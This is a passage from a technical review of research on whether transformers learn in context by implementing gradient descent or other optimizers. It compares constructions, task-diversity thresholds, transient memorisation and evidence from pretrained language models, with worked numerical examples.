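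If deep transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a network with a mesa-layer, which performs regularised least squares, should do at least as well with far fewer layers. A two-layer network, with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer, outperformed the seven-layer transformer, and standard transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper. This is weak evidence about what the standard transformers learned, because regularised least squares is the right method for fully observed linear sequences, and a layer that performs it would improve performance whatever algorithm the other networks had learned.

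The model's mistakes are more informative about its algorithm than its successes. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the seven-layer model on sequences, then gave it a regression prompt in the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$. A first layer that pairs every token with its successor produces the correct pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ but also useless pairs such as $(y_1, x_2)$. A least-squares fit to all these pairs first gets worse as the prompt grows and then improves. The transformer's error followed a similar curve, which would not be expected from an algorithm that used only the correct pairs.

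The tests were negative when all sequences shared one transition matrix, which the network could store. A single linear layer then had a much lower error than one gradient step, the weights showed less structure, and the probes for $A^{-1}s_t$ barely improved with depth. Von Oswald and colleagues found no evidence of their mesa-optimizers in this setting, so the positive results don't come from the architecture or the probes alone.

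### Newton's method as a rival account

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the claim is that deep transformers converge too fast for gradient descent. The proposed alternative is the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ by

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k .$$

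For $S = 5$ and $M_0 = 0.1$, the estimates are $0.1$, $0.15$, $0.1875$ and $0.1992$, and the limit is $0.2$. On the sequence $1, 2, 4$ this gives the predictions $4$, $6$, $7.5$ and $7.97$. These are the predictions of gradient descent after one, two, four and eight steps. In general, if $M_0$ is a multiple of the identity, $k$ Newton iterations give the same prediction as $2^k$ gradient steps. (Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$, so in their case the correspondence isn't exact.)

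We therefore learn little from finding a number of gradient steps that matches a layer's predictions, and need to look at how that number grows from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on noiseless prompts with $20$-dimensional inputs and up to $40$ examples. They fitted a new output layer to each hidden layer, then found the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to that layer's errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

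They then made the problem harder for gradient descent. Half of the input directions had $100$ times the variance of the other half, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent needed about $2{,}000$ steps, while the transformer still performed like $21$ Newton iterations. This rules out twelve plain gradient steps as an explanation of the 12-layer model. It also rules out the preconditioned step that one linear layer provably learns, because that layer uses the same matrix for every prompt.

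The case for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Fu and colleagues also built weights by hand that carry out $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. Twelve layers would allow only four iterations, so the trained network is not running their construction either. BFGS, another fast method, fits the layers about equally well, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method (one that uses curvature).

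GD++ may be such a method. Fu and colleagues attribute the speed of Newton's method to the powers of $S$ in its predictions, which grow exponentially with the number of iterations. Under gradient descent, the powers grow by one per step. In GD++, each layer turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into a cubic polynomial in $\lambda$, so the powers can reach $3^k$ after $k$ layers. Fu and colleagues also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. Curvature-corrected gradient descent and Newton-like methods are therefore more similar than their names suggest, and no experiment described here distinguishes between them.

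This evidence counts more strongly against the multi-layer construction for sequences, because each of its layers adds only one power. Conjugate gradient, a classical method that finds the best fit to the prompt that a given number of powers allows, also converged more slowly than Fu and colleagues' transformer. If each layer takes one step, the multi-layer construction can't fit the prompt faster than conjugate gradient, so it can't describe that model. It may still describe the sequence models, which were trained on different data and had fewer layers.

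### Ridge regression, and why equal loss can't decide

The ridge regression account, which goes back to Akyürek and colleagues (2022), describes what a network computes more than how it computes it. A network could find this penalised least-squares fit by gradient descent, Newton's method or some other method. The multi-layer construction and the mesa-layer are both meant to compute exactly this solution. Akyürek and colleagues also constructed a chain of transformer layers that takes one gradient step with weight decay, which is a gradient step on the ridge objective. Von Oswald and colleagues object that it isn't clear whether training finds the weights used in that construction.

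We can't distinguish between these accounts by the final loss, because given enough layers and noiseless examples, gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method all reach the least-squares solution, and ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method? (2024)* plots the losses of trained transformers with $1$ to $40$ layers against Newton steps on logistic regression. Such a curve measures speed, but any equally fast method would produce the same curve.

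Distinguishing ridge regression from a few steps of gradient descent requires prompts whose directions differ in strength. In a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, ridge regression with penalty $\mu$ recovers the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ of the least-squares weight, and $m$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ on the summed squared error recover $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^m$. For eigenvalues $4$ and $1$, ridge regression with $\mu = 1$ recovers $0.8$ and $0.5$, and one gradient step with $\eta = 0.2$ recovers $0.8$ and $0.2$. The two methods therefore give the same answer to a query along the strong direction, but their answers differ by a factor of $2.5$ along the weak one.

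## Experiments and theory on training data and training length

In nearly all the theorems and experiments so far, each prompt has a new hidden weight vector, so memorising old ones does not help a network predict. If the training data contain only a limited number of tasks, the best predictor memorises them and identifies which one a prompt comes from. A network that learns to do this may have minimised its loss without becoming a mesa-optimizer.

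### Recognising a task instead of learning it

Suppose that the experimenter draws $M$ weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$ once and then picks one of them at random for each prompt. The labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is $\hat w^\top x_q$, where

$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^M p_m w_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_l^\top x_i)^2\big)} .$$

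This predictor averages over the known tasks and gives most weight to those that fit the examples. If every prompt instead gets a new vector from a standard Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$.

In a small example with two-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of $0.25$, the three training tasks have weight vectors $(1,2)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(0,-2)$. The prompt contains one example, with input $(1,0)$ and label $1$. The three weight vectors give $1$, $-1$ and $0$ for this input, so the tasks' shares $p_m$ are about $0.88$, $0.0003$ and $0.12$, and the averaged weight vector is $(0.88,\, 1.52)$. Ridge regression gives the weight vector $(0.8,\, 0)$. For the query $(0,1)$, the averaging predictor predicts $1.52$. Ridge regression predicts $0$ because the example contains no information about the second weight. Plain gradient descent from zero also predicts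 $0$ after any number of steps, since its weight vector is always a combination of the inputs in the prompt. If the prompt comes from the task $(1,2)$, the correct answer is $2$.

The ranking reverses on a new task, where ridge regression is more accurate than the averaging predictor. If the hidden vector is $(1,-1)$ and the prompt contains ten noiseless examples along each axis, the averaging predictor puts nearly all its weight on the closest training task, $(0,-2)$, and more examples increase that weight. Ridge regression gives $(0.98,\, -0.98)$.

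A network that has learned these three tasks and answers $1.52$ has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, and the mesa-optimizer would do worse. So when a trained network doesn't match the construction, it makes sense to compare its training loss with that of the averaging predictor before concluding that optimization failed. If the two losses are equal, training has succeeded and the constructed solution is not the minimum. If the network's loss is higher, either training fell short of the minimum or the architecture can't compute the average. Von Oswald and colleagues found no mesa-optimizer in networks trained on sequences that all shared one transition matrix, which is the extreme case $M = 1$.

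### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many linear regression tasks a transformer must be trained on before it stops memorising them. They used eight-dimensional inputs, up to $16$ examples per prompt and a noise variance of $0.25$. Their main model had the GPT-2 architecture with eight layers, and they trained it with Adam for $500{,}000$ steps on batches of $256$ prompts. Every prompt had new inputs and noise, so only the weight vectors repeated. They then compared the network's predictions with those of both predictors, on the training tasks and on new ones.

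With up to about $64$ tasks, the network matched the averaging predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the averaging predictor does as $M$ grows.

They then gave the network more prompts for the same set of tasks by increasing the batch size to $512$ and $1{,}024$. The extra data favoured memorising only below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks ($16{,}384$ and $32{,}768$). Above the threshold, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though it had already seen each task thousands of times. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

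Above the threshold, the network learns new tasks from the prompt but has a higher training loss than the averaging predictor, so it hasn't reached the best solution to its own training objective. Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first is that the network stores the tasks imprecisely. To mimic this, they blurred each task in the averaging predictor into a small Gaussian, but the network still did better on new tasks than the blurred predictor. The second is that the network was undertrained, but training a smaller, four-layer model four times as long didn't move its threshold, which stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

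A lack of capacity is harder to rule out. The weight vectors of $32{,}768$ tasks contain about $260{,}000$ numbers, and eight GPT-2 layers of this width have roughly $1.6$ million weights, so the network has room to store them. But it must also compare every stored task with the examples, and nobody has shown that eight layers can do this for so many tasks. More layers or wider embeddings raised the small model's threshold, as expected if capacity were the limit, but wider embeddings did not change the larger model's threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

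The threshold rises slowly with the input dimension, to about $2^{15}$ tasks for $16$ dimensions and $2^{16}$ for $32$. This is encouraging for in-context learning, since the number of tasks needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But as in the previous section, matching ridge regression doesn't show which method the transformer uses.

### What a single linear layer remembers

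A linear attention layer can't recognise tasks at all. Its prediction is linear in the labels, so for a given set of inputs and noise values it depends linearly on $w$, and the average squared error depends on the tasks only through the matrix $R$, the average of $ww^\top$. For Gaussian inputs of variance one, averaging over prompts of $N$ examples as in the earlier derivations gives the best preconditioner

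$$P = R\,\Big(\big(1+\tfrac1N\big)R + \tfrac{\operatorname{tr}R + \sigma^2}{N}\, I\Big)^{-1}.$$

With unlimited tasks, $R$ is the identity and this is the shrunken step. With fewer tasks than dimensions, $R$ and $P$ are both zero in every direction perpendicular to all the training tasks. For long prompts, $P$ becomes a projection onto the span of the training tasks. The layer's weights encode this span, and the layer still takes a gradient step within it.

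This calculation explains a phase transition in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025). They let the input dimension $d$, the prompt length and the number of tasks $k$ grow in proportion, and the number of training prompts grow in proportion to $d^2$. They measure memorisation as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plentiful training data and noiseless labels, this gap approaches $1 - k/d$ times the error of always answering zero, and it vanishes once $k$ exceeds $d$. With $50$ tasks in $100$ dimensions, half of a typical new weight vector lies outside the training tasks' span, and the layer ignores that half.

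Lu and colleagues call the two regimes memorisation and in-context learning, but the layer has the form of a preconditioned gradient step in both. Their transition therefore differs from the one in Raventós and colleagues' transformers. In eight dimensions, the linear layer's transition would occur at about $8$ tasks, compared with more than $16{,}000$ for the transformers. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the dimension, but a deep softmax network can distinguish individual tasks and a linear layer can't.

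The theory also doesn't describe training, because Lu and colleagues fix some weights at zero and merge the rest into one matrix, which turns training into ridge regression with an explicit solution. Parts of their derivation are heuristic, though simulations with around $100$ dimensions agree with it. They find that without regularisation, the error peaks when the number of training prompts equals $d^2$, which is roughly the number of weights, so a layer trained on too little data can fail on new tasks for reasons unrelated to task diversity.

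Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, analyse training by stochastic gradient descent with one new task per step. They train the preconditioner directly, so the problem is convex. For isotropic inputs, the part of the excess loss due to training on only $T$ tasks is at most of order $d^2/T$, up to logarithmic factors. If the input variances fall quickly from one direction to the next, this part hardly depends on $d$. Training the usual attention weights is a non-convex problem, which they leave to future work.

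They present their bound as support for the findings of Raventós and colleagues. The bound does show that learning the preconditioner takes few tasks. But it can't explain why a transformer that could memorise its tasks stops doing so, because each task appears only once in their setup and their model couldn't recognise a repeated task anyway.

Wu and colleagues also compare the best linear layer with ridge regression. The two are different predictors, but their errors are of the same order when the noise is strong enough relative to the signal and test prompts are about as long as training prompts. On much shorter prompts, the layer has a larger error than ridge regression. If the variance in direction $i$ is $i^{-2}$ and test prompts are a hundred times shorter than training prompts, the layer's excess error is about ten times that of ridge regression, up to constant factors.

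### Diversity as variety of task types

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that the literature uses "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks of one type, as above, or the number of different types. Earlier experiments had found that training on several types of regression at once can shorten the initial plateau. To explain this, they study a linear attention layer on linear regression tasks whose weight vectors come from several low-dimensional subspaces, which share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular. They compare this with drawing the weight vectors from a single Gaussian that covers all the subspaces evenly and has the same total variance.

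For two subspaces, gradient flow learns the shared directions first and the others soon afterwards, and the whole process is faster than with the single Gaussian. If two eight-dimensional subspaces share four directions, the weight vectors have an average variance of $1/8$ in each shared direction and $1/16$ in each of the other eight, compared with $1/12$ in every direction for the single Gaussian. The shared directions grow faster at first because their variance is larger. Once their growth has raised the value weight, the remaining directions grow quickly too, as they do in heads of higher rank.

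In this model, the uneven variance speeds up training, and variety matters less than the paper's title suggests. A linear layer's loss depends on the tasks only through $R$, so one Gaussian with variances of $1/8$ and $1/16$ in the same directions would produce exactly the same training path as the two subspaces. Kwon and colleagues also see shorter plateaus in GPT-2 models, where variety itself could play a role.

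Their result on new tasks follows the same logic as the projection above. The trained layer handles every task in the span of the training subspaces, including combinations that never occurred in training, and fails outside it. For long noiseless prompts and a weight vector at an angle $\theta$ to the span, the formula for $P$ gives an error of $\sin^2\theta$ times that of always answering zero, which is a quarter of that error at $30$ degrees. Success on tasks outside the training distribution therefore doesn't imply success on arbitrary tasks.

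### Solutions that appear and later fade

Training length can also reverse the result. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic classification data that a model can solve either by in-context learning, which takes the answer from the examples in the prompt, or by recalling the answer from its weights. In-context learning emerged first, but recall then replaced it while the training loss kept falling. They observed this across a range of model sizes and datasets.

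The same thing happens in linear regression with an intermediate number of tasks. The learning curves of Raventós and colleagues (2023) showed it, and Panwar and colleagues (2024) analysed it briefly. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with $2.65$ million weights on between $1$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and also on unlimited tasks. The inputs had eight dimensions and each prompt had $16$ examples, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but the noise variance was half as large.

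With very few tasks, the networks converged directly to the averaging predictor. For $16$ to $128$ tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the averaging predictor. Networks with $182$ or $256$ tasks ended between the two, and those with $362$ or more converged to ridge regression and stayed there. This threshold is far lower than the $2^{14}$ tasks of the eight-layer model, so no single number of tasks separates memorising from learning, even for the same kind of regression problem.

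Carroll and colleagues also recorded each network's predictions on a fixed set of prompts throughout training and found the main directions in which they varied. One of the two leading directions separated ridge regression from the averaging predictor, although the analysis used neither predictor's outputs. Up to the threshold, networks trained on more tasks followed paths that bent further towards ridge regression on the way to the averaging predictor.

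### Why the general solution comes first

It's no surprise that the averaging predictor wins in the end, since it has the lower training loss. But why does training visit ridge regression beforehand? Carroll and colleagues suggest a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they borrow from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ samples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of

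$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, acts as an effective number of parameters. The loss term grows faster in $n$, so a simple but less accurate solution can lead at first and lose later.

For example, if ridge regression has a loss $0.01$ higher than the averaging predictor and a $\lambda$ lower by $10$, it is preferable until about $9{,}100$ samples. If the loss gap is only $0.001$, it remains preferable until about $117{,}000$. Adding tasks extends this period because it narrows the loss gap and makes the averaging predictor more complex. With very few tasks, the averaging predictor is both simpler and more accurate, so training never detours toward ridge regression.

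Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises at nearby weights. As predicted, $\lambda$ for networks that memorise increased with the number of tasks, and rose above the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour begins. Above $32$ tasks it unexpectedly stopped increasing, which they take as a sign that these networks only approximate the averaging predictor.

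The account is plausible but incomplete. The formula describes Bayesian inference with a growing dataset, and nobody has derived a counterpart for gradient training. Taken literally, it also implies that every network eventually stops behaving like ridge regression, but the networks trained on many tasks never stopped. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons but don't settle the question.

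### Reaching a solution and staying there

In the convergence theorems, a network that converges to the construction gets arbitrarily close to it and stays close. Comparing a network with ridge regression after a fixed number of steps shows only how close it is at that step. The small models of Raventós and colleagues, trained on up to about $1{,}000$ tasks, were closest to ridge regression at a time proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled that time. A run that looked like a success for in-context learning at that point would have looked like a failure later in training.

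The loss curve doesn't show the change. The loss can be flat before training is finished, and in the runs of Singh and colleagues it kept improving while in-context learning disappeared. Noticing this requires testing on new tasks during training. Anyone who claims that training "reaches" the in-context solution on a finite set of tasks therefore needs to specify how many tasks there were and when they made the comparison.

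### Two thresholds on Markov data

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give the most detailed account of these transitions in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, which uses sequences of symbols rather than regression. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains with ten states each. The general solution is an induction head, which estimates from the context what usually follows the current symbol. The memorising solution compresses the context into a vector that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's transition probabilities from the weights. When they transplanted this vector from one sequence into another, the network predicted according to the wrong chain, which is strong evidence that it uses the vector this way.

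They find two thresholds. Below about $94$ chains, the network memorises before an induction head can form. The two compete because the part of the network that predicts better early on receives most of the gradient. Making the induction head form more slowly roughly doubled this threshold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing, which makes memorising easier, raised it tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Of $64$ runs with $94$ chains, some formed an induction head early and others had none after $50{,}000$ steps.

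Above $94$ chains, the network generalises first but memorises later if trained long enough. The time it takes to memorise grows steeply with the number of chains $K$, approximately like $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, so the general solution should last about $25$ times as long with $6{,}300$ chains as with $3{,}500$. Gibson and colleagues infer from this growth that the network would never memorise above a threshold of about $7{,}000$ chains. They attribute this threshold to the network's capacity, mainly to how many chains the last non-linear block can decode.

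If they are right, a network that generalises between the thresholds hasn't finished optimising. One that generalises beyond $7{,}000$ chains would have finished, because the general solution is the best its architecture allows, even though a larger network could achieve a lower loss.

This would also answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open, but the evidence is indirect. The upper threshold is extrapolated from shorter training runs on Markov chains. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, the threshold rose steeply with the size of the vector that identifies the chain. The larger regression model of Raventós and colleagues showed no such dependence on embedding width, so limited capacity may not explain why that model stays at ridge regression.

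## Evidence from pretrained language models

Language models train on ordinary text, where the examples of a task are unmarked and the lowest achievable loss is unknown. This makes it much harder than in the synthetic experiments to tell whether training has reached a gradient-based mesa-optimizer. Researchers have mostly compared in-context learning with fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on examples of one task).

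### In-context learning as hidden fine-tuning

The comparison goes back to Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They begin with a linear layer that gradient descent trains on inputs $x'_i$. Each example adds the product of an error signal $e_i$ and its input to the weights, so the trained layer computes

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x).$$

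The last sum is linear attention with the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues use this equivalence in the other direction to show that, without the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt has the form of a weight update.

However, any values fit this form, so the identity holds even for random weights. The sum is a gradient step only if the values are a model's errors on some loss, as they are in the construction. *Learning without training* (2025) uses a similar identity to treat context as a small change to the weights of the non-linear block after attention. If the context changes the attention output from $a$ to $a+\delta$, applying the next matrix $W$ to $a+\delta$ gives the same result as applying $W + W\delta a^\top/\lVert a\rVert^2$ to $a$. This is also true of any $W$, trained or not.

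The experiments therefore have to carry the argument. Dai and colleagues took two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, then separately fine-tuned its key and value matrices on the same examples, with one step per example in the same order. They used four measures of similarity:

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
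|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrects | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine between the changes to the attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between the attention scores on the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of the attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

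The first measure is one-sided, so a method that was always right would score 100 per cent on it whatever its algorithm. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model was right 70.5 per cent of the time without examples, 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with examples in the prompt. The other similarities are modest, and the largest of them starts from a high baseline.

Dai and colleagues also added a running average of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. Average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But they note that this change strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which was already known to help language models, so the gain can be explained without gradient descent.

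### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length one before taking differences, so the subtraction no longer cancels the original output. Suppose the output without examples is $z$, and the prompt and fine-tuning each add an unrelated random vector $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. The measure gives $0.25$ for these two unrelated changes, more than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average falls from $0.187$ to $0.102$.

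They then applied the same procedure to a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn in context, so any similarity can't come from a learned mesa-optimizer. Averaged over the five datasets they report, the similarity of the attention outputs was about $0.09$ for both the trained and the untrained network. It was higher, at $0.12$, for a network that kept only its trained embeddings and normalisation layers, so this measure doesn't detect anything that the model learned.

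The result for attention scores is less clear. Deutch and colleagues also corrected that measure to compare changes in the scores. With this correction, the trained model averages $0.22$ and the untrained one $0.15$, though most of the gap comes from a single dataset. Their summary that untrained models do at least as well holds for the outputs but not for the attention scores.

They also point out that fine-tuning changes a layer using gradients from all the later layers, while in a forward pass a layer has access only to earlier ones. When they let each layer learn from its own guess at the next token instead, one corrected similarity rose from $0.102$ to $0.167$ and the other from $0.267$ to $0.336$. They couldn't rule out that this variant's larger gradients caused the increases.

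This is at most weak evidence against the construction. As Deutch and colleagues stress, Dai and colleagues take the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to its own weights, whereas the construction takes the gradient of a small linear model that exists only in the activations. That gradient can be computed without information from later layers.

### Do real weights look like the construction?

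Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, test the construction more directly. The construction's key and query matrices are zero everywhere outside one identity block. For token vectors of the size used in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, they calculate that more than $99.99$ per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices should be zero, and about $75$ per cent of the entries in the value matrix. They find far fewer zeros in the trained model's matrices, even when they count entries below a small threshold as zero.

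The obvious reply is that a different weight pattern can compute the same function. For a token $(x, y)$ with scalar entries, the constructed key matrix is the first one below. If the network stores its tokens rotated by 45 degrees, and the layer's matrices rotate with them, the key matrix becomes the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

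Rotating the coordinates can remove every zero from the constructed weight matrix without changing any attention score. A language model need not keep inputs and labels in separate coordinates, so testing for sparsity reveals little about whether it has reached the constructed solution. This answers an objection but provides no positive evidence that the model has reached that solution. Rotation does preserve the matrix's rank, but low rank wouldn't identify the solution either, because ordinary attention heads have low rank by design.

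Shen and colleagues also compared checkpoints of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, between $310{,}000$ and $380{,}000$ training steps. With eight examples in the prompt, its in-context ability on four datasets hardly changed, while its key, query and value weights kept drifting. They conclude that in-context learning doesn't depend on one setting of the weights. That is right, but a family of settings implements the construction, so the weights can drift without leaving it. An average over all the weights also can't show whether the heads responsible for in-context learning changed. Because the model already had the ability at the first checkpoint, the comparison doesn't show how it arose.

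Shen and colleagues also question how a network would obtain the number of examples $N$, which the construction needs for its factor $\eta/N$. The trained linear layers stored a factor that suited their training prompts, and softmax attention largely avoids the problem by normalising its scores.

Another defence is that nobody made so broad a claim. In the 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and call it unreasonable to assume that gradient descent on linear models explains the flexibility of large transformers. This is a good answer to the hypothesis that Shen and colleagues set out to test, which covers every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task. Shen and colleagues concede that this hypothesis may be too strong.

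That answer is incomplete, because the same paper proposes that gradient descent drives in-context learning in transformers generally. Von Oswald and colleagues extended the account by letting a non-linear block turn the inputs into features before attention fits a linear model to them, and they showed that this works for sine curves. The extension makes the idea more plausible for language but also harder to refute, because if the features can be chosen freely, many layers that weight labels by similarity would fit the description.

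### The order of the examples

Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but a language model's output changes with the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news articles, labeled by topic, in ten different orders. They measured how much its outputs varied by summing the standard deviations of its output probabilities over the vocabulary. The outputs varied much more than those of a model fine-tuned on the same articles, even when fine-tuning used small batches or Adam. GPT-J and Qwen-7B behaved similarly.

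Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' work. Shen and colleagues tested such variants and found them still less sensitive to order than prompting. However, they evaluated the fine-tuned models only every 20 passes over the examples, and the sensitivity decreased as training went on, so their comparison leaves out the models after a single pass, when order should matter most.

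The construction can also depend on the order of the examples once it has several layers. Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$ and the query $3$. Two gradient steps of size $0.1$ on half the summed squared error predict $2.7$ in either order. Two stacked layers of the construction, the first of which corrects each label using only the examples up to that point, predict $2.82$ in this order and $2.94$ in the reverse order. (This is a calculation for one case, not a published result.) Order sensitivity therefore rules out exact batch gradient descent on the prompt, but not this distorted version of it.

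### Comparing the answers

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples, for up to 200 passes, and compared the fine-tuned model's ten most likely next tokens with the prompted model's. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy on news topics. It took 512 examples to reach 69 per cent, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was about the same for models from 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

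This is good evidence that prompting doesn't have the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also overlapped little, even though both models in each pair were trained by gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues also tried to match the construction more closely by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, because the construction stores its initial linear model there. The gap remained, but this fine-tuning still minimises the language-modelling loss at the end of the network, while the constructed layer minimises a squared error on its own tokens. They acknowledge that they couldn't search all the subsets of weights that might contain an inner model.

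### Recent studies and the limits of observation

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts in which each example has a score. They construct attention weights that imitate REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that weights its updates by reward. They also report that attention in several language models correlates strongly with the scores, although a model that merely copies from the best examples would show the same correlation.

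Regression prompts written as text allow a sharper test. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models up to 49 pairs of numerical inputs and outputs and asks for the next output. The predictions of least squares and ridge regression on such prompts are known, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers linear regression a useful test, although the task leaves out the meaning of language. Meaning seems to matter, since *Variable names provide priors* (2026) finds that informative variable names let language models predict numbers from less data. A gradient step from zero on the numbers alone would ignore the names, but a mesa-optimizer could still use them to set its starting point.

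The best-known rival account involves function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on a few examples and insert into a different context, where they can trigger the same task (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026). *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces this kind of mechanism in addition problems whose answers are all one too large, and finds that several attention heads each send part of the function "add one". This resembles recognising and combining known operations more than fitting a model from scratch. But a fitted weight vector also summarises the examples, so finding a function vector doesn't reveal how the model computed it.

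Researchers who study function vectors intervene in the model, which is an advantage over the comparisons above. Researchers who only observe a finished model can't tell apart algorithms that give the same outputs, and without an untrained model as a control, they can't attribute a similarity to training. A mismatch doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer either, because one might operate in a few heads or on features that nobody compared. To identify a gradient step, researchers would have to locate the supposed error signal, change it, and check that the answer changes by the amount the step requires.

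Even that would establish only what the model computes. Showing that training converged to that computation would also require repeated runs and checkpoints from much of training.

### A language model with the solver built in

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether building the optimizer into the architecture helps. It replaces softmax attention with an improved mesa-layer, which solves a regularised least-squares problem at every token. The new version uses conjugate gradient as its solver and can gradually forget old tokens. With zero solver steps, it reduces to gated linear attention, a form of linear attention with the same forgetting.

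The MesaNet paper reports results for models with up to a billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens of text. The largest MesaNet matched a transformer of the same size in average next-token prediction, but it was better early in a sequence and worse later. On tasks that require unscrambling words after 100 examples, it scored $10.1$ per cent, compared with $7.3$ for gated linear attention and $7.0$ for the transformer. On recalling information from the context, it scored $41.8$, compared with $52.3$ for the transformer.

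A least-squares solver is thus useful for modelling text, which makes it more plausible that training would favour one if it could find one. But MesaNet's designers built the solver into the architecture, so training did not have to find it. As von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge, training discovers the objectives, by choosing the keys, values and rates of forgetting, but not the optimizers. A standard transformer would also have to get from random weights to a working algorithm, which is the difficult step.

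The differences in performance weakly suggest that standard transformers do something else. If a transformer had learned much the same solver, it would probably have similar strengths, but it is far better at recall and worse at unscrambling. The objective also needed changing for text. An earlier mesa-layer, which couldn't be trained with forgetting, had a perplexity (a measure of next-token error) about 23 per cent worse at around 400 million weights. So if ordinary language models do fit linear models to their context, they probably don't weight all of it equally, whereas the construction's mesa-objective does.
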